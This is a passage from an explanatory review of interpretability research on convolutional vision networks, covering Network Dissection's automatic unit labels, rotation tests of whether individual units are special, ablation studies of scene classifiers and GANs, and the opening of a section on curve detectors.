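In the last layer, raters rejected 29% of the automatic names and 9% of the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human descriptions, because it includes only units whose human description raters had already approved once. It also leaves out 62 of the layer's 256 units, so it can't measure how often the algorithm names a unit in which people see no theme. Like the crowd workers' test on 60 images, it covers only the strongest responses.

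The longer paper breaks the results down by type of unit. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic names for the 114 object units, against 90% of the human descriptions. For the 21 scene units, the automatic names did slightly better, at 86% against 81%, a difference of one unit. Texture units had the largest gap, with raters accepting 39% of the automatic names and 96% of the human ones. People could describe nearly all 23 of these units, so a lack of recognizable patterns can't explain the algorithm's failures there.

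### Patterns that Broden has no word for

Network Dissection can't name a unit well if Broden has no label for what the unit detects. First-layer units typically respond to an edge at a particular angle or to a contrast between two colours, but Broden has no labels such as "vertical edge" or "red next to green". Its closest labels are eleven single colours and 47 textures, which Bau and colleagues acknowledge fit only a minority of first-layer units. This explains why raters accepted so few of the automatic names in that layer, while people's own descriptions did nearly as well there as in the middle layers.

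None of Broden's six categories is for shapes. The closest labels to "curve" are in its texture collection, whose categories include "spiralled", "interlaced" and "crosshatched", according to *Describing Textures using Natural Language*. But those labels apply to whole images, not to a single curved line in a photograph of something else. Network Dissection therefore could not have given the name "curve" to the curve detectors that researchers reported in InceptionV1 in 2020, however reliably those units responded to curves. It would have named them after something that often has curved edges, or left them unnamed.

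For example, in the fourth layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, the algorithm assigned the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines", and the texture label "chequered" to one that the person had labelled "windows". In each case, both labels plausibly fit many of the same images, but they would lead to different predictions about new ones. A unit for horizontal lines, unlike one for crosswalks, should respond to window blinds.

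Zhou and colleagues list further reasons why the method may fail to name a unit that people could name. Some concepts, such as the corner of a room, are hard to put into a word and don't appear in Broden. A unit may also be too specific. For example, one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will have a low IoU with "chair", because it misses the rest of every chair. The lamp units in the scene network have the same problem, since each responds most to one type of lamp. The enlarged map can also be a few pixels out of place, which lowers IoU most for small objects. Finally, the method scores one unit at a time, so it won't find a concept that several units represent only as a group.

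The list also includes a possible bias toward large networks in the count of unique detectors. A layer with 2,000 units has more chances to match different concepts than one with 256, even if the same proportion of units can be named in both.

### Replacing the hand-drawn labels

Broden's labels cover only Broden's images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used a segmentation model to label other images automatically in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). The model is a separate network that assigns the pixels of a photograph to objects, parts and materials, and it was trained on ADE20K, one of the hand-labelled collections in Broden. With it, the researchers could score a scene network on Places photographs outside its training set. They could also study networks that generate images, which nobody could have labelled in advance.

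The segmentation model and a program that names colours supplied 1,825 concepts. This total makes the growth in vocabulary look larger than it was. The paper's detailed counts, which add up to 1,823, include 1,452 parts but only 335 objects, compared with 584 in Broden. Bau and colleagues had added the top, bottom, left and right half of every object as four extra parts. These halves would account for 1,340 of the parts, leaving about 112 with names of their own, such as "head". The list no longer includes scenes or textures, and it still has no category for shapes.

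The 2020 version marks the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and keeps the minimum IoU at 0.04. Because the mask is twice as large, a unit can take the name of a concept that covers up to 25% of the pixels. A concept the same size as the mask still needs to overlap only 7.7% of it. For a colour of average size, the share of the mask that must overlap the colour falls from 74% to about 39%.

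Bau and colleagues applied this version to a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 of the 11 colours. These counts aren't directly comparable with those from 2017 because the images, vocabulary and threshold had all changed.

The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU with human labels is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If it misses an airplane that a unit correctly detects, the unit's score drops. A score can also be too high, because the segmentation model and the scene network both learned from photographs of scenes and may make some of the same mistakes, which count as agreement.

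Unit 150 in the VGG-16 network shows that IoU alone is a limited measure of what a unit detects. None of the network's 365 scene labels is "airplane", although five, including "airfield" and "hangar", concern aviation. The unit's IoU with the regions that the segmentation model labels as airplane is 9.0%. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, where the labels don't come from the segmentation model, by checking whether its highest activation in each image exceeded a fixed value. This test separated airliners and warplanes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airliner and warplane images it detected and the share of other images it correctly excluded.

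## Are single units special? The rotation test and the comparison of networks

A layer's output at one position in the image is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Any weighted sum of these numbers is a direction. For example, 0.6 times a lamp unit plus 0.8 times a bed unit is a direction, and researchers can find its top images and IoU as they do for a unit. A single unit is the simplest direction, with all the weight on that unit. If most directions are as easy to name as units are, researchers learn little about how the network divides up its task by naming a unit.

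In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in networks trained on handwritten digits and in an AlexNet. Using images the networks had not seen in training, they collected those with the highest activation for some units and those with the highest weighted sum of activations for some random directions. Judged by eye, the two kinds of collection were equally coherent. They concluded that meaning in the higher layers belongs to the space of activations as a whole and not to its individual units, though they acknowledged that the top images don't explain how a unit or direction responds to other images.

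Bau and colleagues treated this as the default hypothesis. Their alternative was that nameable directions are unusual and training aligns them with the units. If the default is right, replacing the units with random directions should leave the number of concepts found about the same, even if the particular concepts change. If training aligns concepts with units, the number should fall.

### Rotating a layer

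Bau and colleagues used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. The 256 activations at one position can be thought of as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. A rotation turns the axes and leaves all distances and angles between points as they were. The researchers drew a rotation Q at random, with every possible rotation equally likely, and multiplied the activations by it. If f(x) is the layer's output for image x, the rotated output is

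r = Q f(x)

Each of the 256 numbers in r is a weighted sum of all the original activations. The squares of the weights in each sum add up to one, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and the lamp unit contributes only a little to most of the numbers in r.

The rotation loses no information, because the transposed matrix Qᵀ reverses it. If g is the rest of the network, the original output is g(f(x)). A network that reverses the rotation before applying g computes g(Qᵀr), which equals g(f(x)) for every image, so its accuracy is the same.

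When Bau and colleagues dissected the rotated layer, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations at various points along the shortest path from the original axes to the fully rotated ones, and the count fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full-rotation test ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on a 365-category version of Places and the other on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, but it dropped further in the Places network, which had more detectors to begin with.

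They also tested whether the upper layers could use rotated activations without the rotation first being reversed. Starting from the 365-category network, which had an accuracy of 50.3%, they froze the convolutional layers and retrained the three layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. A small difference is expected because the next layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs, so its weights can incorporate the reverse rotation. Classification therefore doesn't depend on having nameable units at that point in the network. But the frozen layers had learned their filters before the rotation was applied, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network could have learned equally useful features in a scrambled form.

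### How both sides could be right about what they saw

For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best of the rotated directions. In most cases the unit had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. The exception was heads, where the top images of one rotated direction looked highly consistent, and only its lower IoU over the whole dataset showed that it matched heads less well than the unit did. Someone who had seen only the top images could reasonably have called that direction a head detector, and Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at top images.

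A possible explanation, which neither group tested, is that a random direction still weights some units much more heavily than others. Of 256 random weights, the largest is likely to be nearly three times the typical size. The few images that score highest may be those that make the unit with that weight extremely active. In ordinary images, the combined contribution of the other 255 units would outweigh that unit's. The direction's top images would then resemble those of a single unit, but its responses to other images would not.

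The choice of training photographs can't explain the disagreement, because the number of unique detectors also fell in the network trained on ImageNet. The weaknesses of the IoU method can't easily explain it either. The low threshold, the gaps in Broden's vocabulary and the number of directions were the same before and after the rotation, which makes the rotation test fairer than any comparison between two networks. After the rotation, the number of unique detectors was still a fifth of what it had been, so random directions are not meaningless, though they match far fewer concepts than the units do.

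### Better than random directions, but not necessarily the best

The result shows only that the units do better than randomly chosen directions, which is a weak test in a space this large. A rotation of 256 axes can turn them in 32,640 independent ways (one for every pair of axes), and each random rotation follows only one path through these possibilities. The steady decline under partial rotation means that the unit axes do better than typical sets of axes near them, but a small, well-chosen rotation might still raise the count.

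The best direction for a concept may well combine several units, as it did for cows' heads in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' study. Later methods learn such directions from data instead of drawing them at random.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) makes a related distinction between an axis being privileged and an axis representing a single thing. An axis is privileged if it carries more information about some target than a random direction does. A unit that responds to both horses and dogs could therefore pass the rotation test easily, even though "horse detector" and "dog detector" would both be poor names for it.

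### Why ReLU singles out the units

Researchers now mostly attribute the result to the function applied after each layer's weighted sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, calls a set of axes privileged when some operation in the network treats them differently from other axes. ReLU privileges the unit axes because it acts on each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that this is the only reason the unit axes are special. If every direction were equivalent, nothing would make activations gather around any particular axis, but a function applied unit by unit breaks that symmetry.

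Rotating the axes before ReLU changes what a network can compute, as an example with two units shows. Suppose their weighted sums are (1, −1) for one image and (1, −2) for another. ReLU sets the negative values to zero and turns both pairs into (1, 0), so later layers receive the same values for both images. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives roughly (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). These differ, and no later step in the original network could reproduce that difference, because ReLU has already erased it.

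Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found that only two kinds of change pass through ReLU without loss: reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Both keep each unit on its own axis. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that the same kind of restriction holds for other common functions, including the sigmoid and GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU.

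Godfrey and colleagues also tested this experimentally. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, they transformed a layer's sums before ReLU, froze everything up to that layer and trained the later layers further. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reordering and rescaling did. The AlexNet whose upper layers Zhou and colleagues retrained had lost almost no accuracy, because its rotation came after ReLU, with only a weighted sum between the rotation and the retrained weights.

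### Networks without ReLU at the output

If ReLU is responsible, removing it should remove the units' advantage. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input and then applies ReLU. The second was the same design without the ReLU after the addition. The third was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that also has no ReLU after the addition.

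In the standard ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. In the modified version it stayed constant, and in the ConvNeXt it rose. This strongly supports the explanation, since the standard and modified ResNets differ mainly in one function. But both networks without ReLU at that point also started with far fewer interpretable units, so their counts could not have fallen much. The rotation result therefore applies to particular layers, not to vision networks in general. Someone who wants to name units in a recent network first needs to check what happens to the layer's output.

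The argument from ReLU gives a reason why the unit axes differ from other directions, but not why they should line up with lamps and beds. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes a ReLU network that learned to report the features of items in several contexts. No unit in the trained network handled just one context, although that would have been the tidy solution. Instead, the units were active across several. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) adds that most of the evidence that units are special is indirect, and that several researchers assume instead that networks store information in directions or larger subspaces, with units as a special case.

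### Do separately trained networks find the same axes?

If the task itself favours certain axes, two networks trained separately should end up with similar units. Alternatively, both networks could represent the same information along axes that differ by an arbitrary rotation. *Convergent Learning* (2015) treated this as a matching problem, reordering the units of one network to see how closely they line up with those of another.

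Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the claim that task demands fix the axes. They start from two networks whose activations match up to a linear transformation, both at one layer and at the next. A ReLU unit is flat while its input is negative and rises once it is positive, so the next layer's values have a kink wherever that input crosses zero. A linear transformation can stretch or turn those values but can't remove the kink. The kinks of one network must therefore coincide with those of the other, which forces the units themselves to match, apart from order and scale. The share of units that match is at least

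m(ε) / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m(ε) is the smallest number whose nonlinearity any network of that design must use to bring its error down to ε. In a layer of 256 units, a task that needs 200 of them guarantees that at least 78% match. A task that needs only 50 guarantees 20%. The theorem is therefore most informative for hard tasks and networks with few units to spare. Real networks almost never match exactly, as Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge, and they prove approximate versions for that reason. None of the versions implies that people will have words for the shared axes.

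Measurements are consistent with a partial match between the units of different networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training images. In both early and late layers, the units of two networks resembled each other more than expected by chance, and the resemblance weakened when the researchers rotated the axes. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another. When they allowed any linear transformation at the join, the combined network almost matched the originals' accuracy of about 91%. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of units, it lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. This suggests that much of the difference between the two networks, but not all of it, is in the order and scale of their units.

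The same comparison in language models gives a weaker result. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* examined the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No function acts on each of its axes separately, yet the study found some preference for them, so functions like ReLU can't be the whole explanation. It also reports, from work by Khosla and colleagues, that the axes of convolutional networks lie much closer to the optimal alignment. Units therefore seem to be a better starting point in convolutional networks than in language models.

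### What changes the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues also used the count of unique detectors to compare networks, mainly in the last convolutional layer of each. Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They took this as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. For a given design, training on scenes gave more unique detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, in line with what crowd workers had found in the earlier study.

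The last layers of these networks also differ greatly in size, and the figures for object detectors in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* show how much this matters. The ResNet has 152 layers, and its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units.

| Network | Training photographs | Units named after an object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 21 |
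| AlexNet | Places | 81 of 256 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 of 2,048 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 of 2,048 | 84 |

The ResNet trained on Places has eight times as many units as the AlexNet but covers about twice as many objects. The share of units named after an object is similar, at 38% in the ResNet and 32% in the AlexNet. Most of the ResNet's extra units repeat names that other units already have, so it has about nine units per object, compared with two in the AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG had the most unique detectors of all kinds per unit. The advantage of training on scenes also depends on whether one counts object units or the different objects they cover. The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object units than the one trained on Places, but they cover fewer objects.

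To study layer size directly, Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's upper layers, replaced them with a simple average of each map, and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy hardly changed. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, but this increase can't be attributed to size alone because the upper layers changed at the same time. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it recognize scenes.

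The training task strongly affects which detectors a network develops. Several research groups had trained AlexNets without human labels, for example to add colour to grey photographs, reassemble scrambled pictures or predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. The one trained on sound had some object detectors, perhaps because recognizing people and cars helps to predict sound. A ResNet that learned to write captions for photographs developed many object detectors, so category labels aren't the only kind of human description that can produce them.

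Three AlexNets that started from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which puts each unit's activations on a common scale during training, raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more freely as it learns. This can't be the full explanation, because ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalization and have the most detectors, and ReLU still acts on each unit separately afterwards.

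### When detectors appear, and whether they last

Zhou and colleagues followed one AlexNet through training on Places. Object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is 2.56 million images, or roughly one pass through the training set. Some units settled even earlier, including one that detected snowy mountains by step 2,446. The researchers saw no sign that units in the last layer generally start as texture detectors and later become object detectors, but what some individual units detected did change. Two units that ended up detecting cars and airplanes had both detected roads first.

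They then took networks trained on ImageNet or Places and continued training them on the other dataset. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their concept when a network moved from ImageNet to Places, and 135 did in the opposite direction. One unit changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Among the 117 units that changed on the way to Places, the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. Only 13 moved to a similar type of object, and 8 showed no clear pattern. Many units may therefore have needed only a modest adjustment to receive a completely different label.

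### What a count of matched words measures

The number of unique detectors depends on Broden's vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how much of a layer people can understand. The vocabulary also favours some networks over others. A network trained on ImageNet may have separate units for several breeds of dog, but they all count as one unique detector, for "dog". Much of Broden comes from a collection of labelled scenes, which suits networks trained on Places.

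A network with more unique object detectors is also not necessarily better. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of many networks and tested them on other collections of photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better. However, the networks fell into two clear groups, and those trained on human labels were ahead on both measures, which would produce a correlation by itself. On some collections of objects, the ResNet trained on ImageNet did best even though the one trained on Places had more unique object detectors. The clearest counterexample is the rotated AlexNet, which kept its accuracy after losing four fifths of its unique detectors.

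## What the network loses when units are removed

A unit may detect an object reliably and still have little or no influence on the network's answers. For example, a unit may respond to every bed in a collection of images, but the next layer may give its output a weight near zero, or other units may respond to beds too.

Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a unit. Researchers set the unit's output to zero and measure any fall in accuracy. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used this method to find the few units that matter for each kind of object. Later studies tested whether the units with the clearest preferences are also the ones whose removal reduces accuracy the most.

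### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's preference with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged the unit's activation over the test images of each class, then compared the highest of these averages with the mean for all the other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

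Later papers call this index CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activity selectivity. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit whose mean activation is 3 on its preferred class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5.

The index measures a unit's preference for a class rather than for something in the picture. In a collection of indoor scenes, a unit that detects walls would have similar average activity in every class and so a low score, however reliable it was. A high score doesn't guarantee a single preferred class either. With 365 classes, a unit that averages 4 on twenty of them and 0 on the others still scores 0.90. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of a unit's information about the class. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also takes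 into account how well a unit distinguishes several classes.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" describes removal experiments on a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In the ResNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

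The results with batch normalization were consistent with this. It made networks better able to withstand the loss of many units and also made those units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the optimized images that activate them, may be misleading. But they had measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the result would hold for units that respond most strongly to a feature such as a lamp.

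### Damage to particular classes

Removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that detects beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Every class has the same number of test photographs, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

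Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the plotted layers, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points.

The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test photographs for each. As a control, Zhou and colleagues used a version of the rotation test. They rotated the layer at random, set one of the rotated values to zero and reversed the rotation, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. The worst-hit class generally lost less than when they removed a unit, even though picking the worst class inflates both results equally.

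The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less than others to overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective unit does more damage to the class whose accuracy falls most. Units with a higher IoU for some concept showed the same pattern more weakly, perhaps because a unit for beds or trees contributes a little to many classes.

Training can change how much a network depends on single units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer during training, removing a unit lowered accuracy on any one class much less than it did without dropout. Using Network Dissection, they also found far fewer interpretable units in that layer. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower, so a network can do nearly as well with information spread more evenly across its units.

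### Twenty units out of 512

Bau and colleagues carried out the most detailed ablations in their 2020 study, on the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they removed the 512 units one at a time and ranked them by the damage to that class. They then removed groups of units, without retraining the network. To measure the damage, they used a two-way test: whether the network could tell the class from all the others, with chance at 50%. For ski resorts, the results were as follows:

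| Units removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units, fewer than 1% of the layer, cut the network's advantage over chance at recognizing ski resorts by more than half. Removing twenty eliminated nearly all of it but hardly affected overall accuracy. With only those twenty units left, the network could still recognize ski resorts almost as well as before, but little else.

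Ski resorts are typical in this respect. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes in turn, two-way accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the results don't depend on picking units that happened to matter for particular test images.

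### Do the labels explain the damage?

The researchers chose the units for their effect, so removing them was certain to do some damage. The informative results are how few units it took, how little accuracy fell on the other classes, and how well the twenty units worked alone. None of these results depends on how the units are labelled.

The four most important units for ski resorts were ones Network Dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is an argument for the labels because all four are plausible things to find at a ski resort, but people can connect many sets of four objects to a given kind of scene. Removing a unit also doesn't show whether it responds to snow specifically or to any bright, smooth slope, because ski resorts would be harder to recognize in either case.

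Bau and colleagues also compared importance with IoU across the whole layer. They counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is just under three. Units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one or none. This is better evidence than the ski-resort example because the IoU scores don't depend on the ablations. It suggests that the easily named units are among the most widely used. But the correlation doesn't test whether individual labels are right, since a snow unit would strengthen it even if the classes that depended on that unit had nothing to do with snow.

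A stronger test is to predict the damage from the labels. Zhou and colleagues gave a simple classifier each last-layer unit's IoU scores for all 1,198 concepts and trained it to predict which class would suffer most from the unit's removal. After training on the units of three AlexNets, it was right for 38.67% of the units in two others. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, although a fair baseline would be somewhat higher if a few classes often suffer most. Predictions based on the unit's response to the scene classes themselves were no better, at about 38%. What a unit detects therefore helps predict what the network loses, but the classifier used the whole list of scores, not just the highest-scoring concept, and was still wrong for about six units in ten.

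Researchers can also choose units by what they respond to and then remove them. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They found units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written words, using images designed to locate such preferences in the human brain. They then trained a classifier on the network's output to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and removed each group of units in turn.

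Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten most affected categories. Removing the scene units made almost no difference on those ten. Across all categories, those that activated a group of units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when that group was removed. The correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57, compared with close to zero for random groups of the same size.

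These results show that what units respond to can predict how the network uses them, at least for large groups of units. In one late layer, more than a third of the units belonged to one of the four groups. The labels were less reliable for predicting which categories would lose accuracy when the units were removed. Face units mattered most for several breeds of dog and for categories such as "seat belt", whose photographs often include people. Word units mattered for padlocks and book jackets, but also for insects.

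Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial images, which contain changes too small for people to see but which make a network give a wrong answer. One such change made VGG-16 label a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas where there were none. Over 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the correct class or the false one. This supports the evidence from ablation that the important units affect the network's answer, but it also shows that a snow unit can stop responding while the snow is still plainly visible.

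### Removing trees and adding doors

A network that creates images offers a more direct test, because removing a tree unit should remove trees from the picture. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network, called the generator, learns to turn a list of random numbers into an image that resembles the training photographs. A second network is trained at the same time to tell the generated images from real ones. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they can only help produce objects, not detect them.

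In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They compared the activation maps of 512 units in one layer with the trees in the finished images. This time they selected units by label rather than by the effect of removing them, choosing the 20 with the highest IoU. Setting these 20 to zero reduced tree area by 53.3% across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The result is good evidence that the tree labels describe what these units do, although nearly half the tree area remained.

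Bau and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they chose 20 door units by IoU and set them to a high activation at one position in the image. A door often appeared, in a size and style that suited the building, most easily where there had been a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activation almost never produced a door. The units can therefore cause a door to appear, but only if the surrounding activity is suitable. Bau and colleagues don't know how the later layers suppress the misplaced doors.

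Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had earlier chosen units by their effect on the picture. They defined the effect of a set of units on an object as

effect = E[area with the units forced on] − E[area with the units forced off]

where E is the average over images and positions, and the areas are relative to how common the object is. In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen this way eliminated most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows in a generator of bedrooms were just as hard to remove. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned which objects a room must have: a conference room needs chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

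A simpler possibility is that common objects remain after 20 units are removed because many other units can also produce them. In a network that generates images of living rooms, 65 units in one layer matched sofas. The 2020 study also found a unit in a kitchen generator whose activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. Large windows often appeared even when that unit was inactive, so other units must have been able to produce them.

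The 2018 study also tested labels that people had assigned by eye. The researchers looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units and marked 20 units whose images had obvious visual defects. They then removed those 20 units and measured the effect on generated images that strongly activated them. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Looking at ten images per unit was therefore enough to find units that caused defects, though the gain would be smaller for ordinary images, because the test used images where the defects were likely to appear.

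### Backup units and misleading zeros

A unit can be important to a network and still seem unimportant in an ablation. If five units respond to beds in much the same way, removing any one of them may not hurt performance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when several units were removed together.

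Units that normally have little effect can also take over. If one unit suppresses another in a later layer through a negative weight, removing the first lets the second become active, and the second may supply some of what the network lost. Researchers call this self-repair, and most of the evidence comes from language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by removing each unit twice, once from the intact network and once after removing a main group of units. Removing a backup has little effect the first time but much more the second. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their effect in the intact network, so their lists of 20 would leave out any unit that becomes important only after others are gone.

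Self-repair also occurs in at least one vision network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed whole blocks of layers from a hybrid network and compared the effects with those of meaningless disturbances of the same size. The network's compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

Redundancy and self-repair make ablation understate a unit's importance. They therefore cast more doubt on the finding that selective units hardly matter than on the ski-resort result. Any backups for ski resorts among the remaining 492 units weren't enough to keep accuracy much above chance.

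Setting a unit's output to zero can cause the opposite error. When a snow unit outputs zero, the next layer receives the same signal as when there is no snow. Ablating the unit this way therefore supplies false evidence that there is no snow, in addition to withholding information about it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this effect spoofing. It proposes replacing the output with the constant that harms the network's performance least, which reduces the false evidence but may not eliminate it.

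Other researchers replace the output with its average, or with its value on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors these methods for language models because zeros can push a network far outside its usual range of activations. Zero is less unusual in a network with ReLU, where a unit outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units' outputs with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. But setting 492 units to zero at once creates a state far from any that occurred in the VGG-16's training, which makes its 77.7% accuracy on ski resorts more impressive and its 2.1% accuracy over all classes harder to interpret.

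*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats removal as one point on a scale that runs from a component's normal signal, through no signal, to the reversed signal. Measuring several points could show whether another component switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the change. The ablations of scene classifiers described here tested only complete removal, so they can't distinguish between the two.

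### Networks trained without selective units

Ablation shows how a finished network depends on a unit, but a network that had never had the unit might have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. Training normally minimizes a measure of classification error. They subtracted a term for the average selectivity of the units, using the index from 2018:

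loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, selective units increase the loss, so training discourages selectivity, while a positive α encourages it. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another ResNet, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

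The networks could have kept the same preferences in weighted combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos looked for highly selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too. So a network doesn't need units that strongly prefer one class, though a network that has them may depend on them. This doesn't show whether a network could do equally well without units for beds, snow or trees, because discouraging preferences for whole classes doesn't prevent units from responding to objects that many classes share.

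## Curve detectors: the evidence from their behaviour

Testing whether a snow unit responds to snow itself requires pictures in which only the snow changes, and these are hard to make. Curves are much easier to test, because anyone can draw one on a blank background and change its direction, size or colour without changing anything else. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI took advantage of this to study ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that they believed to be curve detectors.

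They had two other reasons for choosing curves. Researchers broadly agree that units in early layers detect edges, but Olah and colleagues describe considerable scepticism about units for ears, cars and faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, so studying them is a way to find out where the disagreement begins. Curve detectors are also only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace their connections back to the pixels.

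Automatic naming had not helped much with layer 3b. The OpenAI researchers compared their own descriptions of its units with the names from Network Dissection. The method weakly matched many apparent curve, boundary or eye detectors to something else, often an object that a layer so close to the input seemed unlikely to detect. Unit 3b:372 (number 372 in layer 3b) matched "cat" best but appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

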